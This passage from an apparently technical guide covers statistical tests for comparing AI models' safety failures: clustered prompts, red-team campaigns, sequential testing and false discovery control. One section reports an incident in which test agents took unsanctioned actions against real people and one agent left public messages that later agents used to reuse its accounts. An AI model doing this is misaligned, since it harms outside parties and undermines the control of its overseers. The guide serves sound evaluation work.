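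Rosner, Glynn and Lee's test isn't valid when cluster sizes are informative. Datta and Satten's test is valid in that case, but its null hypothesis concerns a random pair from a random cluster. That null hypothesis is sensible if the number of variants only reflects how the team spent its time, but less so if large clusters represent requests that users make more often.

The exact version of Rosner, Glynn and Lee's test has the same minimum p-value of 1/2^k. Its normal approximation can give a smaller p-value when few clusters are affected, as the paired t-test does when there are few failures. Jiang and colleagues describe only a normal approximation for Datta and Satten's test, so that test has the same weakness. A simple alternative is to average the differences within each cluster and run the ordinary sign-flip test on those averages, which also gives every cluster equal weight.

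Neither test was designed for rare severe failures. On the clustered running example, Rosner, Glynn and Lee's test gives a p-value of about 0.2, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary Wilcoxon test. Clustering hardly changes the result because the Wilcoxon test already gives the six failures so little weight. An evaluator who wants a rank test for severe failures can calculate Stephenson's scores for all the pairs and flip the signs of each cluster's scores together.

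### Recent practice with clustered prompts

*BioDisclose* is a good example of how to analyse clustered prompts. Zhu and colleagues calculated each model's share of detailed or worse answers in each of the 24 scenarios. They then subtracted one model's share from another's and tested the 24 differences by flipping their signs. To correct for making ten comparisons, they used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine and so on. For confidence intervals, they resampled whole scenarios.

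These choices changed one of the conclusions. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave detailed answers to 236 of the 480 prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 176. Treating every answer as independent would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.0001, but the scenario-level test gave 0.056, which is not significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction did not cause this difference, because 0.056 was the largest of the ten p-values and the correction leaves the largest unchanged. The 95% bootstrap interval for the gap, 0.4 to 24.0 percentage points, just excluded zero despite the non-significant test, which is a reason to be cautious with bootstrap intervals from only 24 clusters.

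Clustering also widened the intervals by different amounts for different models, although the prompts were identical. Gemini's interval of 24.8% to 49.0% was nearly three times as wide as an ordinary interval for 480 independent prompts. DeepSeek's interval of 43.3% to 54.6% was only about 1.3 times as wide, because its rate of detailed answers varied much less between scenarios. A design effect estimated from one model can therefore be a poor estimate of another's.

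The scenarios may not be independent either, since there are four in each of six subject areas. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 44 detailed answers, 24 were about human gene editing, and three subject areas had none. Claude gave fewer detailed answers than GPT-5.6-Sol overall, with a p-value of 0.036 at the scenario level after Holm's correction. A sign-flip test on the six subject-area differences gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.19. So there is fairly good evidence that the gap would also appear in new scenarios from the same areas, but only weak evidence that it would appear in new areas.

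Twenty-four scenarios are also too few to compare the most severe failures of the safer models. Gemini gave five complete workflows and Claude gave one. Even if these six answers were spread over the scenarios in the way least favourable to Gemini, the one-sided p-value would be at least 1/16.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) used a less careful method in *Mind the GAP*, which tested whether different developer instructions changed how often AI agents attempted forbidden actions. They ran every setup three times and treated the runs as independent, but acknowledged that this made their standard errors too small. Of 18 planned comparisons, 16 were significant after a correction for multiple tests. When they kept only one randomly chosen run of each setup, 13 of the 16 remained significant across 100 random choices.

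That check is useful, but it deals only with the repeated runs. The 84 or so remaining results for each model and set of instructions still came from 42 scenarios with two versions of each request. Flipping the signs of all the differences from a scenario together would have handled both the repeated runs and the similar requests.

### The 122 agent runs

An incident in AI testing shows how much the choice of unit can matter. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions against outside parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents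 took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

If the 19 actions were independent and each was equally likely to come from either model, the probability that Mythos 5 took 17 or more of them would be 191/524,288, or about 0.0004. But AISI ran Mythos 5 more often (43 times, compared with 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol). Adjusting for the number of runs raises the p-value to about 0.0016.

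The larger problem is that the actions weren't independent. AISI explains that the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. An agent that had started on a harmful plan took several further actions to complete it, so the run is a better unit of analysis than the action. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one of its 35 runs, so the other nine affected runs were among Mythos 5's 43.

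The runs aren't paired, so a sign-flip test doesn't apply. Fisher's exact test instead gives the probability that at least nine of the 10 affected runs would belong to Mythos 5 if the affected runs were spread at random across the two models' 78 runs. That probability is about 0.017, more than 40 times the p-value from treating each action as a coin toss.

Even the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. AISI's public summary doesn't give the number of affected runs that depended on this material. The last two rows of the table cover the case where some of Mythos 5's affected runs only continued others and the evaluator merged them.

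| What counts as one observation | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action, assuming equal opportunity | 17 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Each action, adjusted for number of runs | 17 | 2 | 0.0016 |
| Each run | 9 of 43 | 1 of 35 | 0.017 |
| Each run, with two merged into others | 7 of 41 | 1 of 35 | 0.047 |
| Each run, with three merged into others | 6 of 40 | 1 of 35 | 0.077 |

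The comparison has other weaknesses. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. AISI's summary doesn't break these runs down by model, and an uneven split could explain part of the gap. The 122 runs also covered two simulated networks. Anyone who compares these two models because they were the only ones of the seven with incidents has chosen the comparison after seeing the results, so even 0.017 overstates the evidence.

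The p-values only help us judge whether Mythos 5 is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take such actions, not how serious the incident is.

New runs that can't affect one another would give better evidence for that claim. Each run would need its own copy of the environment, with nothing left over from earlier runs, and both models would need the same instructions. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later studied the behaviour in simulated versions of the original evaluation. They report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked people in the simulation even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

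## Red-team comparisons in which the two models did not face the same prompts

Every paired test so far assumes that A and B answered the same prompts. That assumption fails when a red-teamer adapts to each model's replies, because the prompts can differ after the first reply. By the tenth message, the two conversations may share only the attacker's goal.

### Why adaptive testing breaks pairing

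One way to keep the pairs is to prevent the attacker from adapting to the target's answers. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) uses language models to write trick questions about a source text. These attackers never see the target's answers, so every target can get the same questions. But an attacker who can't adapt may miss many failures, and pairing doesn't help if neither model fails on any of the prompts. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, reports that adaptive testing found a higher failure rate on every target that also had a non-adaptive baseline.

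Sending B the attacker's messages to A doesn't make the comparison fair either. The later messages respond to text that B never produced, and the attacker chose them because they seemed to be working on A.

Kaur argues that the unit of an adaptive test is the whole campaign, meaning everything an attacker does to reach one goal against one model. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Counting each message as a trial would exaggerate the evidence as badly as counting each action in an agent's run as a trial. To replicate the trial, someone has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign.

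### Pairing whole campaigns

The evaluator can still pair each campaign against A with a campaign against B that has the same goal, attacker, random seed (the number that fixes an automated attacker's random choices) and budget of attempts. Each campaign gets one score, as a conversation does, and the earlier paired tests apply to the differences between paired scores. If several pairs share a goal, they form a cluster, and the evaluator should flip the signs of their differences together.

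Sharing a goal probably helps most, because some goals are much easier to reach than others. The two campaigns diverge after the first reply, so sharing a seed helps less.

One attack search per model is rarely enough. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, compared several prompt layouts. They tested each layout with the same three attackers, six seeds per attacker and the same number of turns, then scored the results on items the attackers hadn't used in their search. In one condition, the average success rate was 28%, but the standard deviation across the 18 searches was 36 percentage points. With that much variation, two equally vulnerable models tested once each would often differ by 50 points. With 18 searches each, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 12 points.

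The order of the campaigns can also bias the comparison. Suppose a team always attacks A first, and practice raises the team's success rate from 10% in the first session to 20% in the second. With 100 goals and two identical models, B will typically fail alone on 18 goals and A on 8, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.04. Tossing a coin for each goal to decide which model comes first removes this bias. It also makes the sign-flip test better justified, because if the models are alike, the coin toss determines the sign of each difference, even if the models' outputs are deterministic.

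Attacking the models in random order doesn't prevent bias in the measured size of the gap. An attacker who faces a weak B first may learn what works and use it on A, which makes A look worse. Wiping an automated attacker's memory between campaigns prevents this. With human attackers, two people can take one model each, assigned by coin flip. Rosenbaum (2010), in *Design of Observational Studies*, explains why random assignment is better than careful matching. Matching balances only recorded characteristics, while random assignment also tends to balance unrecorded ones, which here might include an attacker's patience.

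Attackers, like reviewers, shouldn't know which model they face, because someone who expects B to be worse may try harder against it. An easy way to check this blinding is to ask the attackers afterwards to guess which model they faced. If they guess right much more often than half the time, the blinding failed.

### Tests for unpaired campaigns

Sometimes the results cannot be paired at all, because a different red team attacked each model or because one team ran far more campaigns against the newer model. The evaluator can then group the campaigns into strata, for example by the difficulty of their goals, and compare the models within each stratum.

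For yes-or-no results, the stratified version of Fisher's exact test works as follows:

1. In each stratum, take as given the number of campaigns against each model and the total number of failures.
2. Calculate how often each possible number of those failures would be B's if the failures were spread at random over the stratum's campaigns.
3. Add up B's failures across the strata. The p-value is the probability of a total at least as high as the observed one.

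If a stratum has n_A campaigns against A, n_B against B and F failures, the probability that exactly k of the failures are B's is

C(n_B, k) × C(n_A, F − k) / C(n_A + n_B, F).

Suppose that a red team spent most of its time with A on hard goals and most of its time with B on easy ones:

| Goals | Failures by A | Failures by B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Hard | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
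| All | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

The models are equally bad at both levels of difficulty, but Fisher's test on the totals gives p = 0.005 against B. The stratified test gives a p-value of about 0.6.

Losing the pairs barely changes the p-value when only one model fails. If B fails in six of 100 campaigns and A in none of 100, the unpaired test gives p = 0.014, almost the same as the 1/64 (0.016) from McNemar's test. Uneven numbers of campaigns have a larger effect. With 150 campaigns against B and 50 against A, six failures by B and none by A give only p = 0.17, because B would be expected to have most of the failures even if the two models were equally likely to fail.

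For graded severity, *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* uses a stratified Stephenson rank-sum statistic. Within each stratum, the evaluator ranks both models' campaigns together by severity, with 1 for the least severe. A campaign with rank r gets the same kind of score as in the paired test, C(r − 1, h − 1), where h is a group size chosen in advance. The statistic is the sum of B's scores over all strata. Within each stratum, B's total is the number of groups of h campaigns in which the most severe result was B's. To get a p-value, the evaluator shuffles the model labels within each stratum many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

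For example, suppose a stratum has three campaigns against A, with severities of 0, 1 and 3, and three against B, with severities of 2, 7 and 10. With h = 3, ranks 1 to 6 have scores of 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. The campaigns against B have ranks 3, 5 and 6, so their scores total 17. Two of the 20 ways to assign the labels give B a total of at least 17, so p is 0.10. Three strata with these same results would give a combined p of about 0.006.

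Both tests assume that, within a stratum, any campaign could just as easily have been run against the other model. This assumption holds if the evaluator assigned campaigns at random. Otherwise, the strata correct only for recorded differences.

### Prompts chosen because one model failed on them

Developers often collect the prompts that made an old model fail and run them on its successor. *CART*, for instance, stores complete attack records partly for such regression tests. These tests can show whether known failures are gone, but they can't show that the new model is safer.

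Suppose that A and B each have a 5% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. A fails on about 50. The evaluator then runs B on only those 50, and B fails on about 2.5. McNemar's test on these 50 prompts would give a p-value below one in a trillion, although the models are identical. Even if B were twice as likely to fail as A, it would fail on only about five of the 50. Choosing prompts this way favours whichever model is run second, which is usually the one under suspicion.

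The evaluator used the same outputs to choose the prompts and to score A, which biases the comparison. Running A again on the 50 prompts gives about 2.5 failures, the same as B. Scoring fresh outputs from both models removes this bias and makes the sign-flip test a valid test of whether the models behave alike on the chosen prompts.

Generating new outputs doesn't remove the bias from choosing prompts on which A failed. Suppose instead that each model always fails on its own 5% of prompts and never on the rest. A will then fail again on all 50 chosen prompts, and B will still fail on only about 2.5. A is worse on those prompts, but both models have the same failure rate over the full 1,000. The evaluator can avoid this bias by keeping every prompt on which either model failed, about 98 in this example, and running both models on them again. Each model would then fail on about 50.

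Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this kind of unfairness in language tests. For each of 18 models, they filtered test questions to keep those that were hard for that model. The resulting rankings could be unstable and depended heavily on which model was used to filter the questions. In smaller experiments on test sets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's scores fell disproportionately.

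Choosing prompts with a third model, C, avoids directly favouring A or B, but it may still disadvantage whichever is more like C. Phang and colleagues also found that the filter kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed. Prompts chosen because a judge flagged the outputs could similarly include many borderline cases and judge errors, so people should check the flags before using them to choose prompts.

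### How attempt budgets change the comparison

Suppose that attempts are independent and that, for every goal, B fails on 1% of them and A on 0.2%. Over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one failure is 63% for B and 18% for A. The table shows how the comparison changes with the number of attempts. The last column gives the approximate number of goals needed for 80% power in a one-sided paired test at the 5% level.

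| Attempts per goal | A fails at least once | B fails at least once | Ratio | Goals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 5.0 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 4.8 | 120 |
| 100 | 18% | 63% | 3.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 86% | nearly 100% | 1.2 | 50 |

A report could describe B as five times as bad as A or as only 16% worse, and each would be correct for a different budget. Larger budgets reduce the number of goals needed, which helps when goals are scarce, but they don't reduce the total number of attempts. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, both models usually fail, so the comparison gets harder again.

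Unequal budgets can hide a large difference. If A gets 100 attempts per goal and B gets 20, they can both fail on about 18% of goals even though B is five times as likely to fail on each attempt. Kaur points out more generally that a harm rate depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, as well as on the model itself.

The number of strategies an attacker tries has a similar effect. Suppose every strategy has a true success rate of 5% against both models, and the attacker tests each one on 60 prompts and reports the best result. On average, the best of five strategies will appear to succeed about 8% of the time, and the best of 20 about 11%. A model attacked with more strategies will look worse even if the extra strategies were no better. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success rates measured on the prompts used to tune an attack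 from rates measured on new prompts. Scoring the winning strategy on new prompts removes the inflation.

To set equal budgets, the evaluator also needs to fix the unit in advance, such as messages, hours or money. The choice of unit matters because an attacker can send fewer messages per hour to a model that writes long replies. In adaptive campaigns the chance of success changes from one message to the next, so the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply. The evaluator can instead report the share of goals reached after 10, 30 and 100 attempts.

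### When a campaign stops at the first failure

Many attackers stop when they succeed, which is harmless if the outcome is only whether the model failed within the budget. But if the outcome is the worst severity, an attacker who stops at a mild failure may miss a severe one that more attempts would have found. Campaigns scored on severity should therefore use their whole budget.

Stopping early also distorts failure rates calculated separately for each campaign. If a model fails on 1% of attempts and every campaign runs until the first failure, a campaign that stops after T attempts has an observed failure rate of 1/T. These rates average about 4.7%, because the few campaigns that happen to find a failure early have very high rates. Dividing the total number of failures by the total number of attempts largely avoids this distortion.

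The number of attempts before the first failure is also informative. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) models it with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last. A campaign that uses its whole budget without a failure is like a patient who is still alive when the study ends, because we know only that the first failure would have taken more attempts than the budget allowed.

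Leaving out those campaigns would be seriously misleading, because the two models would look almost equally robust. With the failure rates above and a budget of 100 attempts, the successful campaigns take an average of 42 attempts against B and 49 against A. These averages ignore the 82% of campaigns against A in which it never failed.

The logrank test, the standard comparison of two survival curves, correctly accounts for the unfinished campaigns. Whenever a failure occurs, it counts how many campaigns against each model had lasted at least that many attempts. If 40 campaigns against A and 20 against B were still running, the failure had a one-in-three chance of being B's under the null hypothesis. The test adds up B's failures and compares the total with the sum of those chances. It therefore takes into account that B failed after three attempts and A after 80, which a yes-or-no score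 would ignore.

### Stopping the whole evaluation early

A red team may also want to stop the whole comparison once the result looks clear, or add a batch of campaigns because the first batch hinted at a difference. With ordinary p-values, either would raise the false alarm rate, as adding prompts does. Sequential tests based on e-values avoid this. They work like the betting game in Howard and Pimentel's test, except that the evaluator bets on each new result as it arrives. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the stake reaches 20, and the false alarm rate stays at or below 5% no matter how often the evaluator looks or why they stop.

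Turner and Grünwald (2023), in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*, developed such a test for two groups divided into strata. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes one result from each model in the same stratum. Let a and b be guesses of the two models' failure rates, and let m be their average. The stake is multiplied by

[P(A's result at rate a) × P(B's result at rate b)] / [P(A's result at rate m) × P(B's result at rate m)].

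With guesses of 0.2% for A and 1% for B, a failure by B alone multiplies the stake by 1.67 and a failure by A alone multiplies it by 0.33. If neither model fails, the stake hardly changes. Six failures by B and none by A raise it to about 22, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed number of campaigns needs five failures, so being able to stop at any time requires one more failure in this case. Bad guesses make the test slower but don't raise the false alarm rate, and the evaluator can update them from past results before each new pair.

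The evaluator can combine strata by multiplying their stakes. If the models differ in only a few strata, Turner and Grünwald suggest averaging the stakes instead, because the other strata would lower the product. In one of their simulations, every method that used the strata had more power than one that ignored them. That simulation was unusually favourable to stratification because the difference in one stratum was in the opposite direction to the differences in the other two.

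*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) points out that e-values from successive batches can be multiplied even if the first batch's result was the reason for running the second, whereas Fisher's method of combining p-values isn't valid in that case. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) provides sequential confidence intervals for the difference or ratio between two failure rates, and *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) provides a sequential test for comparing the number of attempts until the first failure.

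*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the decision to release a model. After every test, the method gives an upper bound on the probability that the next output will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The developer can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. On records of real coding agents, the bound was tighter than a standard one that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

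The method is designed for one model, and comparing two models' bounds could mislead. The probability of an unseen kind of failure can only fall as testing continues, because each kind that testers discover is no longer unseen. If model A has had 5,000 tests and model B 500, A's bound may be lower just because testers have already found more of A's failures. The basic method also requires tasks drawn at random from expected use, which adaptive red-teaming doesn't provide. An extension allows for a different source of tasks if the evaluator knows how it differs from expected use.

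### How much unequal effort could explain the result

Often someone objects after the comparison is over that model B did worse because the red team tried harder against it. Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis for hidden bias can show how large the difference in effort would have to be to account for the result.

Let G, like Γ in the ovarian cancer study, be the largest factor by which a severe difference could be more likely to fall on B's side than on A's for reasons other than the model. If all six severe differences go against B, as in the running example, the p-value is at most

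[G/(1 + G)]⁶.

This is 0.047 at G = 1.5 and 0.088 at G = 2. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level if effort could have multiplied the odds by 1.5, but not if it could have doubled them.

| Severe differences against B / against A | G = 1 | G = 1.5 | G = 2 | G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 0 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.18 |
| 10 / 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| 12 / 2 | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

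The entries are upper limits on the p-value. If the attackers tried harder against A, the evidence against B is stronger than the p-value in the G = 1 column indicates. At G = 1.5, the p-value for six out of six could be as low as 0.004.

Rosenbaum notes that a large enough bias can overturn any study, so it is useful to ask how large the bias would have to be. Overturning the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer would take a bias of about a factor of six. To withstand that much bias, a comparison of two models would need at least 20 severe differences, all against B. Rosenbaum also warns that running several tests that share an assumption isn't a sensitivity analysis. If the sign-flip test, the t-test and the bootstrap all assume equal effort, their agreement is not evidence that the effort was equal.

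Records of the red team's work can help an evaluator choose G. If the two models are identical but B gets twice as many attempts, and failures are rare, B is about twice as likely as A to be the only one that fails, so G is about 2. When failures are common, G can be much larger. For example, suppose both models fail on 1% of attempts, and A gets 100 attempts per goal while B gets 200. A then fails on 63% of goals and B on 87%, and B is 3.7 times as likely as A to be the only one that fails. An evaluator who used G = 2 here would be too confident that B is worse. A count of attempts doesn't include differences in skill or enthusiasm, so G should be larger still if the attackers knew which model they were facing.

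## Finding which prompts differ, and by how much

A significant result can show that B is worse than A without showing on which prompts it is worse, or by how much.

### What a significant result rules out

The null hypothesis of a sign-flip test on sampled outputs is that the two models behave alike on every prompt. Hardly anyone believes this about two different models, so rejecting it may seem uninformative. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, by Devin Caughey, Allan Dafoe, Xinran Li and Luke Miratrix, answers the same objection for experiments that randomly assign people to a treatment or a control group. Many of the usual tests are also valid for a bounded null hypothesis, under which the treatment raises nobody's score but may lower some people's scores by any amount. A significant result therefore implies that the treatment raised at least one person's score.

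*Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2018) illustrates the reasoning with 16 people, eight of them treated. The treated group's average score is 1.13 higher than the untreated group's. The p-value is 0.040 under the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody, 0.027 if it lowers two people's scores, and 0.002 if it lowers everyone's score by 1. The p-value falls because a high average in the treated group is harder to explain by chance if the treatment tends to lower scores.

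This works only if the test statistic never falls when a treated score rises. The mean difference, the Wilcoxon statistic and Stephenson's statistic meet this condition, but Student's t doesn't, because an extreme score also increases the estimated spread. Suppose severity has no upper limit and one of the six differences of +10 in the running example becomes +1,000. B is now much worse, but t falls from 2.3 to about 1.05 and its p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.15. The sign-flip test on the mean still gives about 0.01.

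### Confidence limits for the largest effects

The same tests can measure how large the effects are. To test whether the largest effect is at most c, the researcher subtracts c from every treated score and runs the test again. The smallest c that the test doesn't reject is a lower confidence limit for the largest effect.

For the third-largest effect, the researcher first moves the two highest treated scores to the bottom of the ranking, as if the treatment had raised them without limit, then proceeds in the same way. Repeating this for every position also gives a minimum number of people with effects above any chosen size. These limits all hold simultaneously at the stated confidence level, so the researcher doesn't need to correct for multiple tests.

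*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* applies the method to chromosome damage in shoe workers exposed to benzene. It matches 20 workers with 20 people who lived nearby and treats exposure as if it were random. The outcome is the percentage of cells with gaps in their chromosomes. With 90% confidence, the largest effect of benzene is at least 11.3 percentage points using the mean difference, 11.1 using the Wilcoxon test and 14.2 using Stephenson's test with groups of ten. With Stephenson's test, exposure to benzene raises the percentage, or would raise it, for at least 15 of the 40 people, and by 5 points or more for at least nine of them.

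The choice of test mattered more for another kind of damage, chromosome rearrangements. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.24, while Stephenson's test gave 0.027 and a lower limit of 4.3 points for the largest effect. A test based on the mean difference gave a similar p-value, 0.024, but a lower limit of only 0.7 points.

Chen and Li (2024) point out in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* that the limits on the number of people affected are cautious because they assume the worst case, in which everyone with a large effect happened to be in the treated group. In an education experiment, the method found that at least 88 of 233 participants had benefited. In this worst case, all 88 were among the 164 treated participants, which is 54% of that group. Since the groups were randomly assigned, about half of all participants would probably benefit.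 Chen and Li use this idea to develop tighter limits.

Counting the people who benefit can also distract from rare, large losses. One simulation in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* gives 95% of people a benefit of 2 and the other 5% a loss of 50. The average effect is negative, but the method establishes on average that at least 36 of the 120 people benefit. The paper presents this as an advantage, especially if the extreme losses are measurement errors. A safety evaluator, however, may care most about the 5% with large losses.

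### Applying these ideas to two models

Chen and Li explain that individual effects are hard to study because researchers can observe only one of each person's two possible outcomes. For example, they cannot observe the same worker both with and without exposure to benzene. But an evaluator can run both models on every prompt, which removes most of this difficulty.

If outputs and scores are deterministic, D is the effect on each prompt, so one positive difference refutes the bounded null hypothesis and no confidence limit is needed.

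If outputs are sampled, the effect on a prompt has to be defined in terms of the two models' score distributions, for example as the difference between their average severities or between their probabilities of a severe output. The bounded null hypothesis is then that, on every prompt, B is no more likely than A to reach any given level of severity. The sign-flip tests remain valid for this hypothesis when outputs are independent, because making B safer on some prompts tends to lower the differences and raise the p-value. Stephenson's test and the Wilcoxon test can therefore both be right when they give opposite results, since B may be worse on some prompts and better on others.

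The evaluator can also calculate a minimum number of prompts on which B is worse. In the running example, all six severe differences go against B, which would happen by chance with probability 1/64. If B were really worse on only one prompt, that prompt could account for one of the six, but the other five would all have to go against B by chance (p = 1/32). If B were worse on two prompts, only four would have to go against B by chance (p = 1/16). The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that B is more likely than A to fail severely on at least two of the 100 prompts, but can't identify which ones.

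Limits like those in the benzene study are still useful when each goal or task was given to only one model, as in some red-team comparisons. If campaigns are randomly assigned to the two models, and six of 100 succeed against B but none of 100 succeed against A, Fisher's test also implies that B does worse on at least two goals. *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* extends the limits to campaigns grouped into strata.

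### Retesting single prompts

With one sampled output per model, no single prompt can give a one-sided p-value below 1/2, because differences of +10 and −10 are equally likely if the models are alike. To find which prompts differ, the evaluator has to sample new outputs from both models on the flagged prompts and test each prompt separately, without counting the original failures.

Suppose the evaluator samples 20 new outputs per model on a prompt. A has no severe failures and B has x. Fisher's exact test gives

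p = C(20, x)/C(40, x).

| Failures by B in 20 outputs | p for that prompt |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.0042 |
| 8 | 0.0016 |
| 9 | 0.00061 |
| 10 | 0.00022 |

Five failures would be enough if this were the only prompt tested. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 prompts, the p-value for each prompt must be 0.0005 or less, so B must fail ten times. If the evaluator retests only the six flagged prompts, the threshold is 0.0083 and seven failures are enough. Retesting six prompts also takes 240 outputs, compared with 4,000 for all 100.

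If B fails half the time on a flagged prompt and A never does, 20 outputs from B have a 94% chance of including at least seven failures and a 59% chance of including at least ten. If B fails 10% of the time, 20 outputs will almost never include seven failures, and an 80% chance of reaching seven would take about 90 outputs per model.

The six prompts can provide strong evidence together even if none does so alone. Suppose B fails twice in 20 outputs on each of them and A never fails. The p-value for each prompt is 0.24, but Fisher's test stratified by prompt gives about 0.0002. The evaluator could then report that B is worse on this group of prompts, but not which of them are responsible.

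### Controlling false discoveries

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the rejected null hypotheses. It may suit an engineer who will accept a few false alarms to find more of the real problems.

The evaluator orders the M p-values from smallest to largest. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which corrects many tests of each model's preferences this way, gives the adjusted p-value for the one in position i:

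adjusted p(i) = the smallest value of M × p(j)/j over all positions j ≥ i.

The evaluator then rejects every null hypothesis with an adjusted p-value below the chosen rate, such as 5%. For example, suppose the evaluator samples 20 outputs per model on all 100 prompts. A never fails, and B fails repeatedly on six prompts and almost never on the rest:

| Failures by B | p | Bonferroni-adjusted p | Benjamini–Hochberg-adjusted p |
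|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.00022 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.00061 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.0016 | 0.16 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.0016 | 0.16 | 0.033 |
| 7 | 0.0042 | 0.42 | 0.069 |

Bonferroni identifies two prompts and Benjamini–Hochberg identifies five. The gain from using Benjamini–Hochberg can be smaller in other settings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulated yes-or-no scores and found that the power to detect the best option was 21% with Bonferroni, 22% with Holm's method and 26% with Benjamini–Hochberg.

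*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the procedure to all 166 tests it reports. At a rate of 5%, the procedure rejects 77 null hypotheses. About four of these rejections would be false alarms on average, but according to the paper, the procedure doesn't identify which ones. The procedure is valid if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense, which is plausible according to the paper because many of its tests share questions and a base model. The 5% applies to the whole list, so if someone picks out the three most alarming prompts from a long list, the share of false alarms among them could be much higher.

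No multiple-testing correction can make up for having too few outputs per prompt. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) treats each of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, as a separate hypothesis, with one result from each of six models. If each result were a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/64. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could then reject any hypotheses at a 5% false discovery rate only if at least 252 prompts reached that minimum.

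Language models can also search for differences by proposing a behaviour and then looking for examples of it. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) gives such an agent standard statistical tests, including Fisher's and McNemar's. The paper compares this approach with heuristic methods that report behaviours based on raw rates or the agent's judgement, without statistical testing. Evaluators should retest findings from such heuristic methods on new outputs, as they would flagged prompts.

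### Detecting a few differences without naming them

Sometimes several prompts have small p-values but none passes a correction for multiple tests. Higher criticism tests whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) adapts it to two tables of counts that may differ in a few unknown categories, such as word counts from two collections of texts that may have different authors. For two AI models, the categories can be prompts and the counts can be the number of severe outputs on each prompt.

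The evaluator calculates a p-value for each of N prompts, orders them from smallest to largest, and computes for each position i

HC(i) = √N × (i/N − p(i)) / √[p(i)(1 − p(i))].

HC(i) is how many standard deviations the number of p-values at or below p(i) is above the number expected by chance. The test statistic is the highest HC(i) among the smallest p-values, often the lowest tenth. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic is above the threshold it would exceed 5% of the time by chance alone. Simulation can estimate this threshold.

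Suppose the evaluator samples 20 outputs per model on each of 100 prompts. On seven prompts, B fails six times and A never does, so each has a p-value of 0.010. Across the other 93, both models fail about 30% of the time and have the same total number of failures, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0.02 and 1. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg identify none of the seven. The stratified Fisher's test on total failures gives a p-value of about 0.07, because the failures on the other prompts add so much noise. But seven p-values are as low as 0.010, when chance would produce only one on average. HC is about 6, and chance would produce a value that high about 3% of the time.

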